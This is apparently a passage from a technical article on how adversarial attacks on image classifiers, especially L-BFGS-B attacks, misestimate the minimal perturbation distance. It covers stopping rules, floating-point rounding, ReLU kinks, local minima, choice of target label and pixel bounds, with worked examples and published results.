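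Fixed iteration limits have caused problems for other attacks too. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, tested two gradient-based attacks from AutoAttack, a widely used evaluation package, on 88 small photographs and 85 larger ones. They recorded the iteration at which each attack found its best result and concluded that the package's default limits mostly stop the attacks too early. The best stopping point varied from image to image, and even their own limits of 500 and 1,000 iterations were sometimes too low. This makes a single limit for all images hard to justify without checking, though it doesn't show that 150 iterations of L-BFGS-B are too few, since its steps are quite different.

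### Convergence at the starting point

Byrd and colleagues put the gradient test before the first step. If the gradient at the original image is small enough, the solver returns that image unchanged and reports convergence.

Consider an untargeted attack that tries to lower the log-probability of the source class, the label the network currently gives. The objective is c‖r‖² + log p_source. Suppose there are two classes and the source logit is 12 higher than the other. The derivative of log p_source with respect to this gap is the other class's probability:

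1 / (1 + e¹²) ≈ 6.1 × 10⁻⁶.

Every component of the loss gradient contains this factor. The size term contributes nothing, because the gradient of ‖r‖² is zero at r = 0. If no pixel changes the gap by more than 1.6 per unit of brightness, every component is below 10⁻⁵ and the run stops without taking a step.

Suppose that each of the 784 pixels of a digit image can reduce the gap by exactly 1 per unit of change, and that every pixel has room to move. Changing each one by 12/784, about 0.015, closes the gap. The L2 size of this perturbation is 12/28 ≈ 0.43, and a slightly larger one changes the label. The solver has stopped at zero with exit code 0 although an adversarial example is very close.

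Steeper networks fail in the same way when the gap is slightly larger. If pixels change the gap ten times as fast, the gap has to be 2.3 larger, since e²·³ ≈ 10.

An outer search over c can't fix this, because the gradient at the original image is the same for every c, so every run stops immediately. Putting the constant on the loss instead gives an algebraically equivalent objective, but any C above about 1.63 then lifts the gradient over the tolerance and the solver starts moving. The difference is due entirely to the stopping rule.

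Tightening pgtol may not be enough either. With a gap of 14, the first step moves each pixel by about 8 × 10⁻⁷ and lowers the objective by at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is below the relative-fall threshold of 2.2 × 10⁻⁹. The solver therefore stops after one iteration instead of none.

A targeted attack with cross-entropy avoids the problem because the loss stays steep when the network is confident in the source class. The gradient components are then close to 1, about 100,000 times the tolerance. The 2013 attack used target labels, so if its loss was cross-entropy, this error did not affect its distances.

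This only works if the program computes the loss directly from the logits z:

−log p_target = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − z_max) + z_max − z_target.

For a gap of 200, the formula gives 200. But if a program computes the probability first and then takes its logarithm, the probability, e⁻²⁰⁰, rounds to zero in single precision. The logarithm is then infinite and the gradient is unusable. Gaps this large can occur in networks trained with defensive distillation, a method that makes the logits much larger.

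Some programs avoid taking the logarithm of zero by replacing very small probabilities with a floor, which can be worse. With a gap of 20, the target's probability is 2 × 10⁻⁹, so a program with a floor of 10⁻⁷ replaces it with a constant. The gradient is then zero, so the solver again stops at the original image and reports convergence. Researchers call this kind of failure gradient masking, meaning that adversarial examples exist nearby but the gradients don't help find them.

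### Rounding in single precision

*Algorithm 778* uses double precision, which has about 15 significant digits, and its suggested values of factr assume this precision. Neural networks usually run in single precision, with about seven digits. Passing a network's output to a double-precision optimiser doesn't restore the missing digits.

Suppose a program computes the whole objective in single precision and gets a value between 1 and 2. Neighbouring single-precision numbers in that range are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so any detectable fall is a relative fall of at least 6 × 10⁻⁸, more than 25 times SciPy's default threshold. The relative-fall test can therefore succeed only if the computed objective hasn't changed, but the line search rejects such a step because it requires a strict decrease. The likely result is 20 failed trials and exit code 2.

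A run that ends with exit code 2 may be as close to the minimum as single precision allows. By the √(δ/c) rule, an error of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ in the objective corresponds to an L2 distance of only 0.0035 when c = 0.01. The exit code, whether 0 or 2, is therefore not enough to decide whether to trust a result. Running the network in double precision removes the ambiguity. Setting factr to about 10⁹ takes less computation and raises the stopping threshold to 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, so the solver stops before trying to make improvements as small as the rounding error.

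Rounding does far more damage if the user supplies no gradient. SciPy can then estimate one by adding 10⁻⁸ to each variable and measuring the change in the objective. For a pixel above 0.25, the sum rounds back to the original value in single precision. The network then receives the same image, so the estimated loss gradient for that pixel is zero.

A black pixel can store a change of 10⁻⁸, but the change is usually too small to alter the computed loss correctly. If the loss is between 1 and 2, its computed value either stays the same or jumps by at least 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Dividing this difference by 10⁻⁸ gives an estimated gradient of either zero or at least 12 in magnitude, whatever the true gradient is. An attack that starts from such estimates can fail even if the network is not unusually robust.

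### Kinks

The convergence argument relies on the gradient changing gradually. In a network built from ReLU units, the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest of several values, add more jumps. Tabacof and Valle used both in their digit network, so the argument does not cover L-BFGS-B there. Their logistic classifier has no such jumps.

The size term can have kinks as well. The L∞ norm has one wherever two pixels tie for the largest change. The plain L2 norm has one at r = 0, where attacks usually start, but the squared L2 norm does not. The formula for the plain norm's gradient gives 0/0 there, so what the solver receives depends on how the software handles that division.

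A kink matters most when the minimum lies on it, and the logit-margin loss puts it there. Take a single pixel that can move from 0 to 2, and let the label change at r = 1:

f(r) = 0.2r² + max(1 − r, 0).

The minimum is at r = 1, the true distance. The slope is −0.6 just below it and 0.4 just above it. Its magnitude stays far above 10⁻⁵, so the projected-gradient test fails at points arbitrarily close to the correct answer.

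The line search can also fail to find an acceptable step. Suppose the solver is at r = 1.05 and decreases r. The slope there is 0.42, so the curvature condition requires a point where the slope's magnitude is at most 0.9 × 0.42 = 0.378. But the magnitude is at least 0.4 between 1 and 1.05, and at least 0.6 below 1. No step meets the condition, even though moving to r = 1 would clearly lower the objective. Unless another safeguard ends the search, the solver will use all 20 of its trials.

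Kinks also distort the curvature estimate. A step from 0.99 to 1.01 changes the slope by about 1.008 over a distance of 0.02, so the estimate is about 50, while the true curvature on each side is 0.4. A shorter step across the kink gives an even larger estimate. These large estimates make the next steps in that direction very short, so the solver is more likely to stop under the relative-fall rule. If the solver crosses a ReLU kink on its way to a distant minimum, the inflated estimate slows it down until the pair from that step drops out of memory.

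Henao tested the standard code on a function whose sharpness depends on an exponent p:

f(x) = (x₁ − 1)² + Σ |xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁²|ᵖ.

The function is smooth at p = 2 and has kinks at p = 1. For p between 1 and 2, its gradient is continuous but changes infinitely fast at some points. Henao compared the standard code with a version modified for non-smooth functions. These are the results for 200 variables and 10 stored pairs.

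| p | Iterations, standard code | Final objective, standard code | Final objective, modified code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 913,377 | 913,377 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 95,096 | 94,262 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 658,486 | 15,227 |
| 1 | 1 | 299,793 | 9,668 |

At p = 1, the standard code stopped during its first iteration after 21 evaluations, consistent with one initial evaluation and 20 trial steps. Its final objective was 31 times that of the modified code. The result at p = 1.1 is in some ways more worrying because that function has a gradient everywhere. Smoothing a network's kinks very slightly may therefore not be enough to make L-BFGS-B reliable.

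Henao deliberately chose a difficult starting point, and the function has a kink in nearly every term. The experiment shows that L-BFGS-B can fail completely on a non-smooth function, but it does not measure how often the method fails on ReLU networks. The small distances reported in 2013 show that it often made good progress on real networks.

The modified code makes three changes. First, it drops the absolute values from the curvature condition, so the slope along the direction only has to become less steeply downhill, and a point on the other side of a kink can qualify. In the example above, any step from 1.05 that lands between about 0.967 and 1 would then be acceptable. Second, it replaces interpolation with doubling and bisection of the step length. Third, it replaces the gradient test with a check for whether some weighted average of recent nearby gradients is close to zero. At r =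 1, weights of 0.4 on the slope −0.6 and 0.6 on the slope 0.4 give zero, so the minimum passes the test.

Henao cites work by Adrian Lewis and Michael Overton showing that full BFGS, which keeps a complete curvature matrix, typically finds local minima of non-smooth functions if the line search uses the weaker condition. This is encouraging for quasi-Newton methods in general, but it doesn't carry over directly to L-BFGS-B, which keeps only a few pairs and uses the stronger condition by default. Liang and colleagues instead adapted PyGRANSO, a BFGS-based solver for non-smooth constrained problems, to attacks on neural networks. PyGRANSO reports how far each solution is from stationarity and from meeting the constraints, so a user can see which runs need more time.

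A network can look robust because the optimiser handles its kinks badly. *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (Grindstaff, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) examined networks whose last layer computes the difference between a maximum and a minimum. Earlier work had found that such networks resist the Carlini–Wagner attack when it uses ordinary gradient descent. Grindstaff and colleagues adapted the attack to the layer's kinks and raised its success rate on handwritten digits, so at least part of the apparent robustness had come from the mismatch between the attack and the layer. The same could happen with L-BFGS-B, which relies even more on smoothness.

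### What an early stop does to the reported distance

In the one-pixel example, a run that stops early just past the boundary, at r = 1.05, has still found a valid adversarial example, which gives an upper bound on d* that is 5% too high. A run that stops just short of the boundary, at r = 0.95, is equally close but has found no adversarial example, and the outer search can't distinguish this failure from a genuine one.

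A false failure can make the final distance considerably too large. In the three-class example from the discussion of the penalty constant, the attack with exact solves succeeds for any C above about 4.81, and the smallest distance it can return is 1.079. The search doubles C from 1, failing at 1, 2 and 4 and succeeding at 8. Bisection then tries 4 again, which fails, and 6, which should succeed. If the iteration limit stops the run at 6 before it reaches the boundary, the search records a failure and never again tries a value below 6. Even if every later run is exact, the search converges to C = 6 and returns a distance of about 1.26, which is 17% too high. If the runs at every value of C fail falsely, the attack returns no distance.

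Tabacof and Valle check only the label after each run, so a run that reached the 150-iteration limit counts the same as one that converged. Their warm starts help somewhat, but each new run starts with the identity matrix as its curvature estimate and has to rebuild the estimate from there.

The exit code can show which failures are worth retrying. An attack that fails with code 1 should be rerun with a higher limit before the outer search moves its lower bound. A failure with code 0 is suspect if the returned image is identical to the starting image. In either case, it is much better to rerun at the same constant with a different tolerance or in double precision than to carry a false failure through the rest of the bisection.

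Stopping early, after the run has crossed the decision boundary, can give a smaller perturbation than continuing to the minimiser. With a small c, the path to the minimiser may cross the boundary and continue well beyond it, so an intermediate point can be closer to the original image than the final one. SciPy can call a user's function after every iteration and pass it the current point. If that function checks the label and saves the closest adversarial example so far, the result no longer depends on where the run stopped after crossing the boundary.

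## Local minima, starting points and target labels

Even if the outer search finds a good penalty constant and every run of the optimiser converges, the reported distance can be far too high, because the optimiser may have reached a stretch of the decision boundary that isn't the nearest one. The boundary can pass an image on several sides, and an optimiser that only moves downhill finds whichever stretch its starting point leads to.

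### A network with one ReLU

Take a single input variable and two classes. Let m(r) be the target's logit minus the source's after a perturbation r:

m(r) = (r − 3) + ReLU(−5r − 1).

The label changes where m rises above zero. For r above −0.2 the ReLU outputs zero, so m = r − 3 and the label changes at r = 3. Below −0.2 the ReLU is active, so m = −4r − 4 and the label changes at r = −1. The true d* is therefore 1. But at the original image, r = 0, the slope of m is +1, so descent moves right and the measured distance is 3.

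The outer search over C can't correct this. With the squared size and the logit-margin loss, the objective is r² + C·max(−m(r), 0). A solver that starts at r = 0 settles at r = C/2 for C below 6, and at r = 3 for any larger C. Doubling C from 1 fails at 1, 2 and 4 and succeeds at 8, and bisection then converges to 6. Every run ends at a local minimum, and 6 is the right constant for that side of the boundary, but the search returns a distance of 3. An exact optimiser would have succeeded at any C above 0.5 and returned a distance of 1.

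The loss has a peak at −0.2, and a descent method that starts at r = 0 moves away from it. Bisecting the segment between the original image and the adversarial example doesn't help either, because the label changes only once between 0 and 3. If the solver starts just below −0.2, the loss falls to the left and the same search returns 1.

### Distances checked against proofs

Measuring this error on a real network requires the true minimum distance. Carlini, Katz and colleagues computed it in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) for a small MNIST classifier with 24 neurons in each hidden layer, about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy. They used Reluplex, a solver that either proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance or returns one.

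Carlini and colleagues took ten test images and targeted all nine wrong labels for each, which gave 90 problems. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack to find a first adversarial example for each problem. They then used Reluplex to test smaller distances by bisection, until the smallest distance with a known example and the largest distance proved safe were less than 0.001 apart. They did this for an ordinary network and for one trained on adversarial examples, in both the L∞ norm and the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute pixel changes. Many of the runs timed out, and the averages below cover only those that finished.

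| Network and norm | Finished | Timed out | Mean distance, attack | Mean distance, proved minimum | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 | 52 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 | 84 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 | 9 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 | 26 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column gives the reduction as a share of the attack's distance, so a reduction of 11.6% means the attack's distance was about 13% above the minimum. Carlini and colleagues draw no conclusion from the six L1 runs that finished on the ordinary network.

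The L∞ result for the ordinary network also needs care, because the runs that finished were the easier ones. Their average attack distance was 0.042, compared with about 0.078 for the 52 that timed out. If the timed-out runs are counted at the best distance Reluplex had found by then, the average reduction over all 90 runs is 6.0%. This is a lower bound, since longer runs might have found closer examples. The adversarially trained network gives firmer evidence because 81 of its 90 runs finished.

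Individual errors were much larger than the averages. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's distance, so the attack's distance was 1.4 to 1.7 times the minimum. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the reductions in L∞ distance ranged from 21% to 47%, so at worst the attack's distance was almost twice the minimum.

If the attack did badly for one target label, it often did badly for other labels of the same image. In the worst cases, gradient descent started by moving away from the nearest adversarial example for most target labels. Trying more labels on such an image may therefore leave much of the error.

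To test what caused these errors, Carlini and colleagues moved the starting point a small step from the original image towards the proved nearest example. Gradient descent then converged to that example, whereas random steps didn't help significantly. Since a small change of starting point was enough, local minima explain the errors much better than a poor constant or an early stop. This fix can't be used in practice, because it requires already knowing the nearest example.

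Marro and Lombardi found smaller gaps in a larger check, reported in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023). They ran seven untargeted attacks on more than 2,200 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using nine small networks per dataset, and compared the closest example from the seven with the exact L∞ minimum. They computed the minimum with the solver from Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake's *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), which is two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. The closest example was on average 4.09% above the minimum on MNIST and 2.21% above it on CIFAR-10. These averages exclude the 12% and 16% of examples, respectively, for which the solver didn't establish an exact minimum.

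Pooling probably helps explain the smaller gaps, since attacks that start and move differently can miss different parts of the decision boundary. Marro and Lombardi also ran the pool with settings that needed much less computation, and the gaps hardly changed, at 4.65% and 2.04%. We would expect this if local minima caused most of the remaining error, because extra iterations only bring a solver closer to the minimum it is already approaching.

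### How far this carries over to L-BFGS-B

Neither study tested L-BFGS-B. But local minima are a property of the objective, so any method that moves downhill from the original image can get stuck in them. Carlini and Wagner tried standard gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam, and all three produced solutions of identical quality. This suggests that the loss and the starting point matter more than the choice of descent method, although L-BFGS-B, unlike these three, estimates curvature from past gradients.

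L-BFGS-B may get stuck in local minima more easily than Adam because it accepts only steps that lower the objective. Adam can accept steps that raise the objective, and its momentum may carry it over a small hill. But L-BFGS-B sometimes takes long steps, which can pass over a shallow local minimum where a method with shorter steps would stop. It is hard to say which effect is larger on a typical network.

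The setting also differs. The proofs cover L∞ and L1, while most L-BFGS-B distances are in L2. The usual L-BFGS-B attack also uses cross-entropy, which adds another error. Larger networks have many more ReLU units, so their boundaries may have more places where an attack can get stuck. An L-BFGS-B distance divided by 1.13 should therefore not be reported as d*. The Reluplex study's more useful finding is that a descent attack can be off by almost a factor of two on a single image, even on a tiny network.

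### Why random starts help so little

In the one-ReLU example, random starts work well. Carlini and Wagner suggest drawing starting points uniformly from a ball around the original image whose radius is the smallest distance found so far. Here that radius is 3, so a start falls below −0.2 with probability 2.8/6, or 47%. The probability that five starts all miss is about 4%.

The chance is much smaller in an image with 784 pixels. Suppose m depends only on movement along one direction in pixel space, and ignore the pixel bounds. Almost all of the ball's volume is near its surface, and a random point's component along that direction has a standard deviation of about 3/28 ≈ 0.11. The chance of a component below −0.2 is about 3%.

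The radius also matters. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, place their random starts at half the smallest distance found so far. In the example, this would lower the chance to about one in 10,000. A step of 0.21 in the right direction would succeed every time. Carlini and colleagues saw the same contrast between random and directed steps. The odds could be better in real networks, because they may have several stretches of boundary closer than the one an attack first finds, and reaching any of them would improve the result.

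Extra starts modestly improved FAB, Croce and Hein's attack. FAB repeatedly replaces the network's decision boundary with a flat approximation and moves towards it while staying close to the original image. Croce and Hein measured robust accuracy, the share of images a network still classifies correctly under attack with perturbations up to a given size. Going from 10 starts to 100 lowered average robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 from 46.18% to 45.47% in L∞, from 36.41% to 35.57% in L2, and by a larger amount in L1, from 33.26% to 29.46%. They write that most attacks benefit from random restarts, especially on networks trained for robustness, so restarts are still worth some computation.

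Restarting an L-BFGS-B attack means repeating its outer search from a new starting point. The many runs within one search don't count as restarts. With warm starts like Tabacof and Valle's, the search tends to stay near the part of the boundary it reached first. If one search takes 21 runs, ten starting points take 210 runs for one image and one label. The original image should be one of the ten, since random starts sometimes lead to worse minima.

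### Which label to aim for

A targeted attack overestimates the untargeted d* whenever another label is closer than the target label. Carlini and Wagner measured this overestimate with their L2 attack.

| Dataset | Nearest label | Random label | Hardest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

Targeting a random label instead of the nearest one raised the average distance by 29% on MNIST, nearly doubled it on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on ImageNet. The ImageNet factor may be too low, because Carlini and Wagner tried only 100 of the 1,000 labels when searching for the nearest one. The ratios are approximate, because all of these distances are upper bounds from an imperfect attack. But the choice of label can clearly matter far more than the average local-minimum error of about 13%.

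The adversarial images that Szegedy and colleagues printed for AlexNet in 2013 all have the label "ostrich". If all 64 images behind their average distance had that target, the average untargeted distance was probably much smaller than the reported figure.

One might try to avoid the choice by running an untargeted attack, but Tabacof and Valle's observation that the untargeted problem is non-convex even for a linear classifier shows why this can fail. Take three classes and one input variable, and measure each wrong class's logit relative to the source's:

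- class A: r − 2, so its boundary is at r = 2
- class B: −3r − 3, so its boundary is at r = −1

An untargeted attack that raises whichever of the two logits is higher moves toward A from r = 0 and returns a distance of 2, although B's boundary is only 1 away. The loss has a peak at r = −0.25, where A and B tie, just as the ReLU created one at −0.2. Attacking A and B separately gives distances of 2 and 1, and the smaller is the true minimum.

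Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, prove a similar result for attacks within a fixed radius. If the classifier is linear and the permitted region is convex, one targeted run per wrong label always finds the best attack, while random restarts of an untargeted attack may miss it. They also attacked a million random three-class linear classifiers with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes gradient steps and returns to the permitted region after each one. In the cases where success was possible, one targeted run per wrong label always succeeded, while the untargeted attack with two random starts succeeded 96.16% of the time. The untargeted attack's success rate fell to 92.39% when only one of the two wrong labels was within reach.

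There is no such guarantee for deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues construct cases in which the ordinary untargeted attack does better. On one well-known MNIST network, their tuned version of ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to 88.21%, compared with the 88.36% they report for the attack that targets each label in turn.

Trying every wrong label also takes many runs of L-BFGS-B. At 21 runs per outer search, the nine wrong labels of a digit require 189 runs, and the 999 wrong labels of an ImageNet photograph require almost 21,000. Tabacof and Valle chose labels at random because they considered a full search too computationally demanding.

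Targeting the runner-up, the wrong label with the highest logit on the original image, takes less computation. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) compared target labels for attacks within a fixed radius and found that the runner-up generally worked better than a random label or the least likely one. However, the runner-up isn't always the nearest label. In the linear example, the runner-up is A, whose logit starts 2 below the source's, while B's starts 3 below. B's boundary is still closer because its logit rises three times as fast as A's.

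FAB takes this into account when it chooses a boundary. For each wrong label, it divides the logit gap by the size of the gap's gradient, which estimates the distance to that label's boundary. This gives 2/1 = 2 for A and 3/3 = 1 for B, so FAB correctly picks B. An L-BFGS-B attack could compute these ratios once at the original image, with one gradient per label, and then run the full search on the few labels with the lowest ratios. On a deep network, the ratio is only a local estimate. In the one-ReLU example it gives 3, the same wrong answer as descent.

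For datasets with many classes, Croce and Hein instead target the labels with the highest logits. Targeting the top ten almost always worked better than the standard version of FAB on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but almost always worse on MNIST. They count any misclassification as a success, whichever label they target. An L-BFGS-B attack meant to estimate the untargeted d* should do the same, since a run aimed at one label may first cross into the region of a closer one.

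Rauber and colleagues' Foolbox uses a simple gradient attack to choose its default target label. This method is quick and usually avoids the most distant labels. But if the gradient at the original image leads away from the nearest boundary, the attack is likely to choose the wrong label.

### Whether curvature information helps

L-BFGS-B differs from plain gradient descent mainly in its use of a curvature estimate. In the one-ReLU network, this estimate can't help it find the nearest boundary, because m is a straight line on each side of −0.2 and its curvature near r = 0 gives no information about the boundary on the left. The solver also has no curvature estimate at the first step, so apart from the effect of the pixel bounds, that step follows the gradient, as in simpler methods.

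Once the solver has estimated the curvature, it takes longer steps in flat directions and shorter ones in sharply curved directions. If the downhill direction is (1, 1) and the curvatures are 10 and 1, the step becomes (0.1, 1), almost entirely along the second variable. This rescaling reaches the same minimum faster when the objective is bowl-shaped, but when there are several minima it can lead to a different one, which may be nearer to the original input or farther from it. If the decision boundary is flat, the shortest L2 path to it follows the gradient of the margin, so rescaling the step can turn the solver away from that path.

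*On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) argues that adversarial training flattens the loss around an image, leaving the gradient with little useful information, and proposes moving along the direction of greatest curvature instead. However, *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability* (2020) cites experiments in which the gradient was already well aligned with that direction, so curvature would add little in those cases.

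*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) compares two attacks that use only a network's output labels. On average, the attack whose perturbations shrank faster produced intermediate examples in more sharply curved regions. This result links curvature with faster progress, but it doesn't show that an optimiser that estimates curvature would find those regions.

Lee and Chandrakasan ran a more direct test on a CIFAR-10 network whose training made it unusually slow to attack. They used a single BFGS update to choose the starting point for PGD. With a budget of five gradient computations, this reduced the network's accuracy to 3.60%, while PGD from a random start reduced it to 7.11%. With 100 iterations, ordinary PGD brought accuracy below 0.1%. Curvature information therefore saved computation on this network, but it wasn't needed to find adversarial examples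 for nearly every image.

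## Keeping pixels within their bounds

The errors described so far can only raise a valid distance above d*. An attack that ignores the pixel bounds can return a distance below d*, because it also searches perturbations that the definition of d* excludes. The network then looks easier to fool than it is.

### A two-pixel example

Take an image with two pixels, (0.9, 0.1), and a network that changes its label once 2r₁ + r₂ reaches 1. Without bounds, the smallest L2 perturbation is (0.4, 0.2), with a norm of 0.447. But this raises the first pixel to 1.3, above the maximum pixel value of 1.

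Clipping that pixel back to 1 leaves the perturbation (0.1, 0.2), so 2r₁ + r₂ is 0.4 and the label doesn't change. Within the bounds, the first pixel can rise by at most 0.1, which contributes 0.2, and the second must contribute the remaining 0.8. The true minimum is therefore (0.1, 0.8), with a norm of 0.806, which makes the unbounded answer 45% too low.

Clipping never moves a pixel farther from its original value, so it can't increase the distance from the original image. The resulting distance is a valid upper bound on the minimal perturbation if the image still has the new label, which has to be checked after clipping.

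*Adversarial Ink* (2023) describes an attack that solves a least-squares problem, clips the result, and rescales the perturbation because the clipped image may keep its original label. In the example, multiplying (0.4, 0.2) by 4 gives (1.6, 0.8), which clips to (0.1, 0.8), the exact minimum. With one linear boundary and the L2 norm, some scale factor gives the exact minimum after clipping whenever a valid perturbation exists. But the attack stops once the perturbation's norm before clipping exceeds the image's norm. In the example these norms are 1.789 and 0.906, so the attack would record a failure. On a deep network, the gradient changes as the perturbation grows, so rescaling one fixed direction is generally not optimal.

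### How L-BFGS-B holds pixels at their limits

L-BFGS-B keeps every point it tries inside the bounds. Suppose the attack on the two-pixel image minimises c(r₁² + r₂²) plus the two-class cross-entropy, log(1 + e^(1 − 2r₁ − r₂)). At the original image, the downhill direction is (1.46, 0.73). The first pixel soon uses up its 0.1 of room, and the solver holds it at 1 while the second continues. The remaining problem has one variable:

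c(0.01 + r₂²) + log(1 + e^(0.8 − r₂)).

The largest c that brings r₂ to 0.8 is 0.3125, and with that constant the attack returns (0.1, 0.8), the true minimum.

At each iteration, the solver chooses again which pixels to hold at their limits when it computes the Cauchy point, so a pixel can leave its limit if the gradient reverses. This takes little computation even when hundreds of pixels reach their limits. Byrd and colleagues show that, after the first segment of the search path, the work for each further segment depends on the number of stored curvature pairs, not on the number of pixels.

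The original version of L-BFGS-B is inefficient in one phase, which the 2011 revision changed. If the best point for the free pixels lies outside the box, the solver shortens every free pixel's move by the same factor. For example, if 300 free pixels each need to move by 0.2 and one of them has only 0.002 of room, all 300 move only 1% of the distance. The solver can hold the obstructing pixel at its bound in the next iteration, so the main effect is extra iterations, which matter if the attack has a low iteration limit.

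The user still has to supply the right bounds. If the solver's variables are the pixels of the perturbed image, the bounds are 0 and 1. If the variables are the changes rᵢ, each pixel needs its own bounds, −xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ. Using 0 and 1 for the changes would prevent pixels from getting darker and let a white pixel reach 2. In the two-pixel example, this mistake would again produce the invalid answer (0.4, 0.2).

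### Projection, clipping and the tanh substitution

Optimisers such as Adam have no built-in bounds, so Carlini and Wagner compared three ways of adding them.

**Projection** takes an ordinary step and then clips every pixel to the box. This can interact badly with momentum, because the optimiser's stored history doesn't reflect the clipping. With a momentum of 0.9 and a steady gradient, the accumulated step grows to ten times the gradient. If the gradient then reverses, the accumulated step keeps pointing out of the box for six more iterations, so the pixel stays at its limit.

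**Clipping inside the objective** leaves the variables unbounded but clips the image before it enters the network. A pixel variable at 1.3 is clipped to 1, so the loss has zero gradient with respect to it. If the best value later turns out to be 0.95, the loss can't move the pixel back. A penalty on the perturbation's size can, but only if it is computed from the unclipped change.

**The tanh substitution** writes each pixel as ½(tanh w + 1) and optimises over w, which can take any value. This keeps the pixel between 0 and 1, but the slope with respect to w becomes very small near those limits.

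The distances in Carlini and Wagner's comparison of losses on MNIST came from the tanh version. The table adds results for the other two methods, which also succeeded on every instance.

| Loss | Target class | Mean L2, tanh | Mean L2, clipping inside | Mean L2, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | Easiest | 1.94 | 2.18 | 1.95 |
| Logit margin | Random | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
| Logit margin | Hardest | 6.03 | 7.50 | 5.89 |
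| Cross-entropy | Easiest | 2.46 | 2.93 | 2.31 |
| Cross-entropy | Random | 4.35 | 5.21 | 4.11 |
| Cross-entropy | Hardest | 7.76 | 9.48 | 7.37 |

Clipping inside the objective gave distances 12% to 24% higher than tanh, so it is clearly the worst of the three. Projection was about as good as tanh with the logit-margin loss and 5% to 6% better with cross-entropy. Projection's problem with momentum barely shows in these averages, even though Adam uses momentum. Carlini and Wagner still chose tanh for their L2 attack.

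The gap between the two losses also depends on how pixels are kept within bounds. In the table, cross-entropy gave distances 25% to 29% higher than the logit margin with tanh, but 18% to 25% higher with projection. L-BFGS-B handles bounds more like projection than like tanh, so the projection figures are probably the better guide to how much cross-entropy increases the distances an L-BFGS-B attack finds.

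### Pixels that start at 0 or 1

Most background pixels in an MNIST image are exactly 0, so they can only get brighter. This makes d* larger than an unbounded calculation would suggest. Suppose all 784 pixels are black and equally influential, but brightening helps the attack at only half of them. The bounds then limit the attack to those 392 pixels, and the smallest L2 perturbation is √2 times as large as it would be if the other half could go below 0. An attack that ignored the bounds would give a distance 29% below d*.

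L-BFGS-B has no numerical difficulty with such pixels, because the projected gradient already takes the limits into account.

The tanh substitution can't represent a black or white pixel exactly, because w would have to be infinite. Carlini and Wagner use a scale slightly above ½ to avoid dividing by zero. *ManiGen* (2020) multiplies by 0.99999 before inverting the substitution. (Its formula says arctan, but arctan(1) is finite. The inverse that breaks down at 1 is artanh.)

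With ManiGen's factor, a black pixel starts at 0.000005. The gradient with respect to w is 2p(1 − p) times the gradient with respect to the pixel value p, so for this pixel it is 100,000 times smaller. Adam largely compensates by dividing each variable's step by the recent size of its gradient. Carlini and Wagner started attacks from completely black and completely white images and found perturbations that gave every digit label.

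L-BFGS does not rescale its first step for each variable in this way. Suppose it were used with the tanh substitution on a purely black-and-white image, and no pixel's gradient exceeded 1 in magnitude. After the substitution, every component of the gradient would be at or below 10⁻⁵ in magnitude, SciPy's default tolerance, and the run would stop at the starting image. There is no reason to use tanh with L-BFGS-B, which enforces the pixel bounds itself.

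Clipping inside the objective introduces a kink at exactly 0, the value of a black pixel. If the software sets the derivative there to zero, the gradient of the loss is zero for every black pixel. The attack can then change only the other pixels, so the network looks more robust than it is.

### Standardised inputs

Many networks take pixel values on a scale other than 0 to 1. A common preparation for ImageNet photographs subtracts 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 from the red, green and blue values and divides the results by 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. If the attack works on these standardised values, the correct bounds are −2.12 to 2.25 for red, −2.04 to 2.43 for green and −1.80 to 2.64 for blue.

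Leaving the bounds at 0 and 1 would confine red to values between 0.485 and 0.714 on the original scale. Most photographs start outside that range, so the solver has to change them before it begins. Any adversarial image it finds is still valid, but its distance from the original is likely to be far too high. If all three channels instead use the widest limits, −2.12 and 2.64, red can reach 1.09 and blue can fall to −0.07, so the reported distance may be below d*.

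The distance also changes with the scale. An L2 distance in these standardised units is about 4.4 times the same distance in pixel units. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) lists other conventions. One version of the Inception-v3 network takes inputs from −0.5 to 0.5, another takes inputs from −1 to 1, and two other networks take values on the 0-to-255 scale with the mean subtracted. One brightness level is 0.0039 on the first scale, 0.0078 on the second and 1 on the third.

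The simplest solution is to make standardisation the first layer of the network and run the attack on ordinary pixels. Foolbox's L-BFGS attack, as Rauber and colleagues describe it, takes one lower and one upper bound for all inputs, so it can't set separate limits for each channel. Foolbox divides pixel differences by the width of the range between these bounds, so its distances are comparable between the 0-to-1 and 0-to-255 scales.

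### Rounding to 8-bit values

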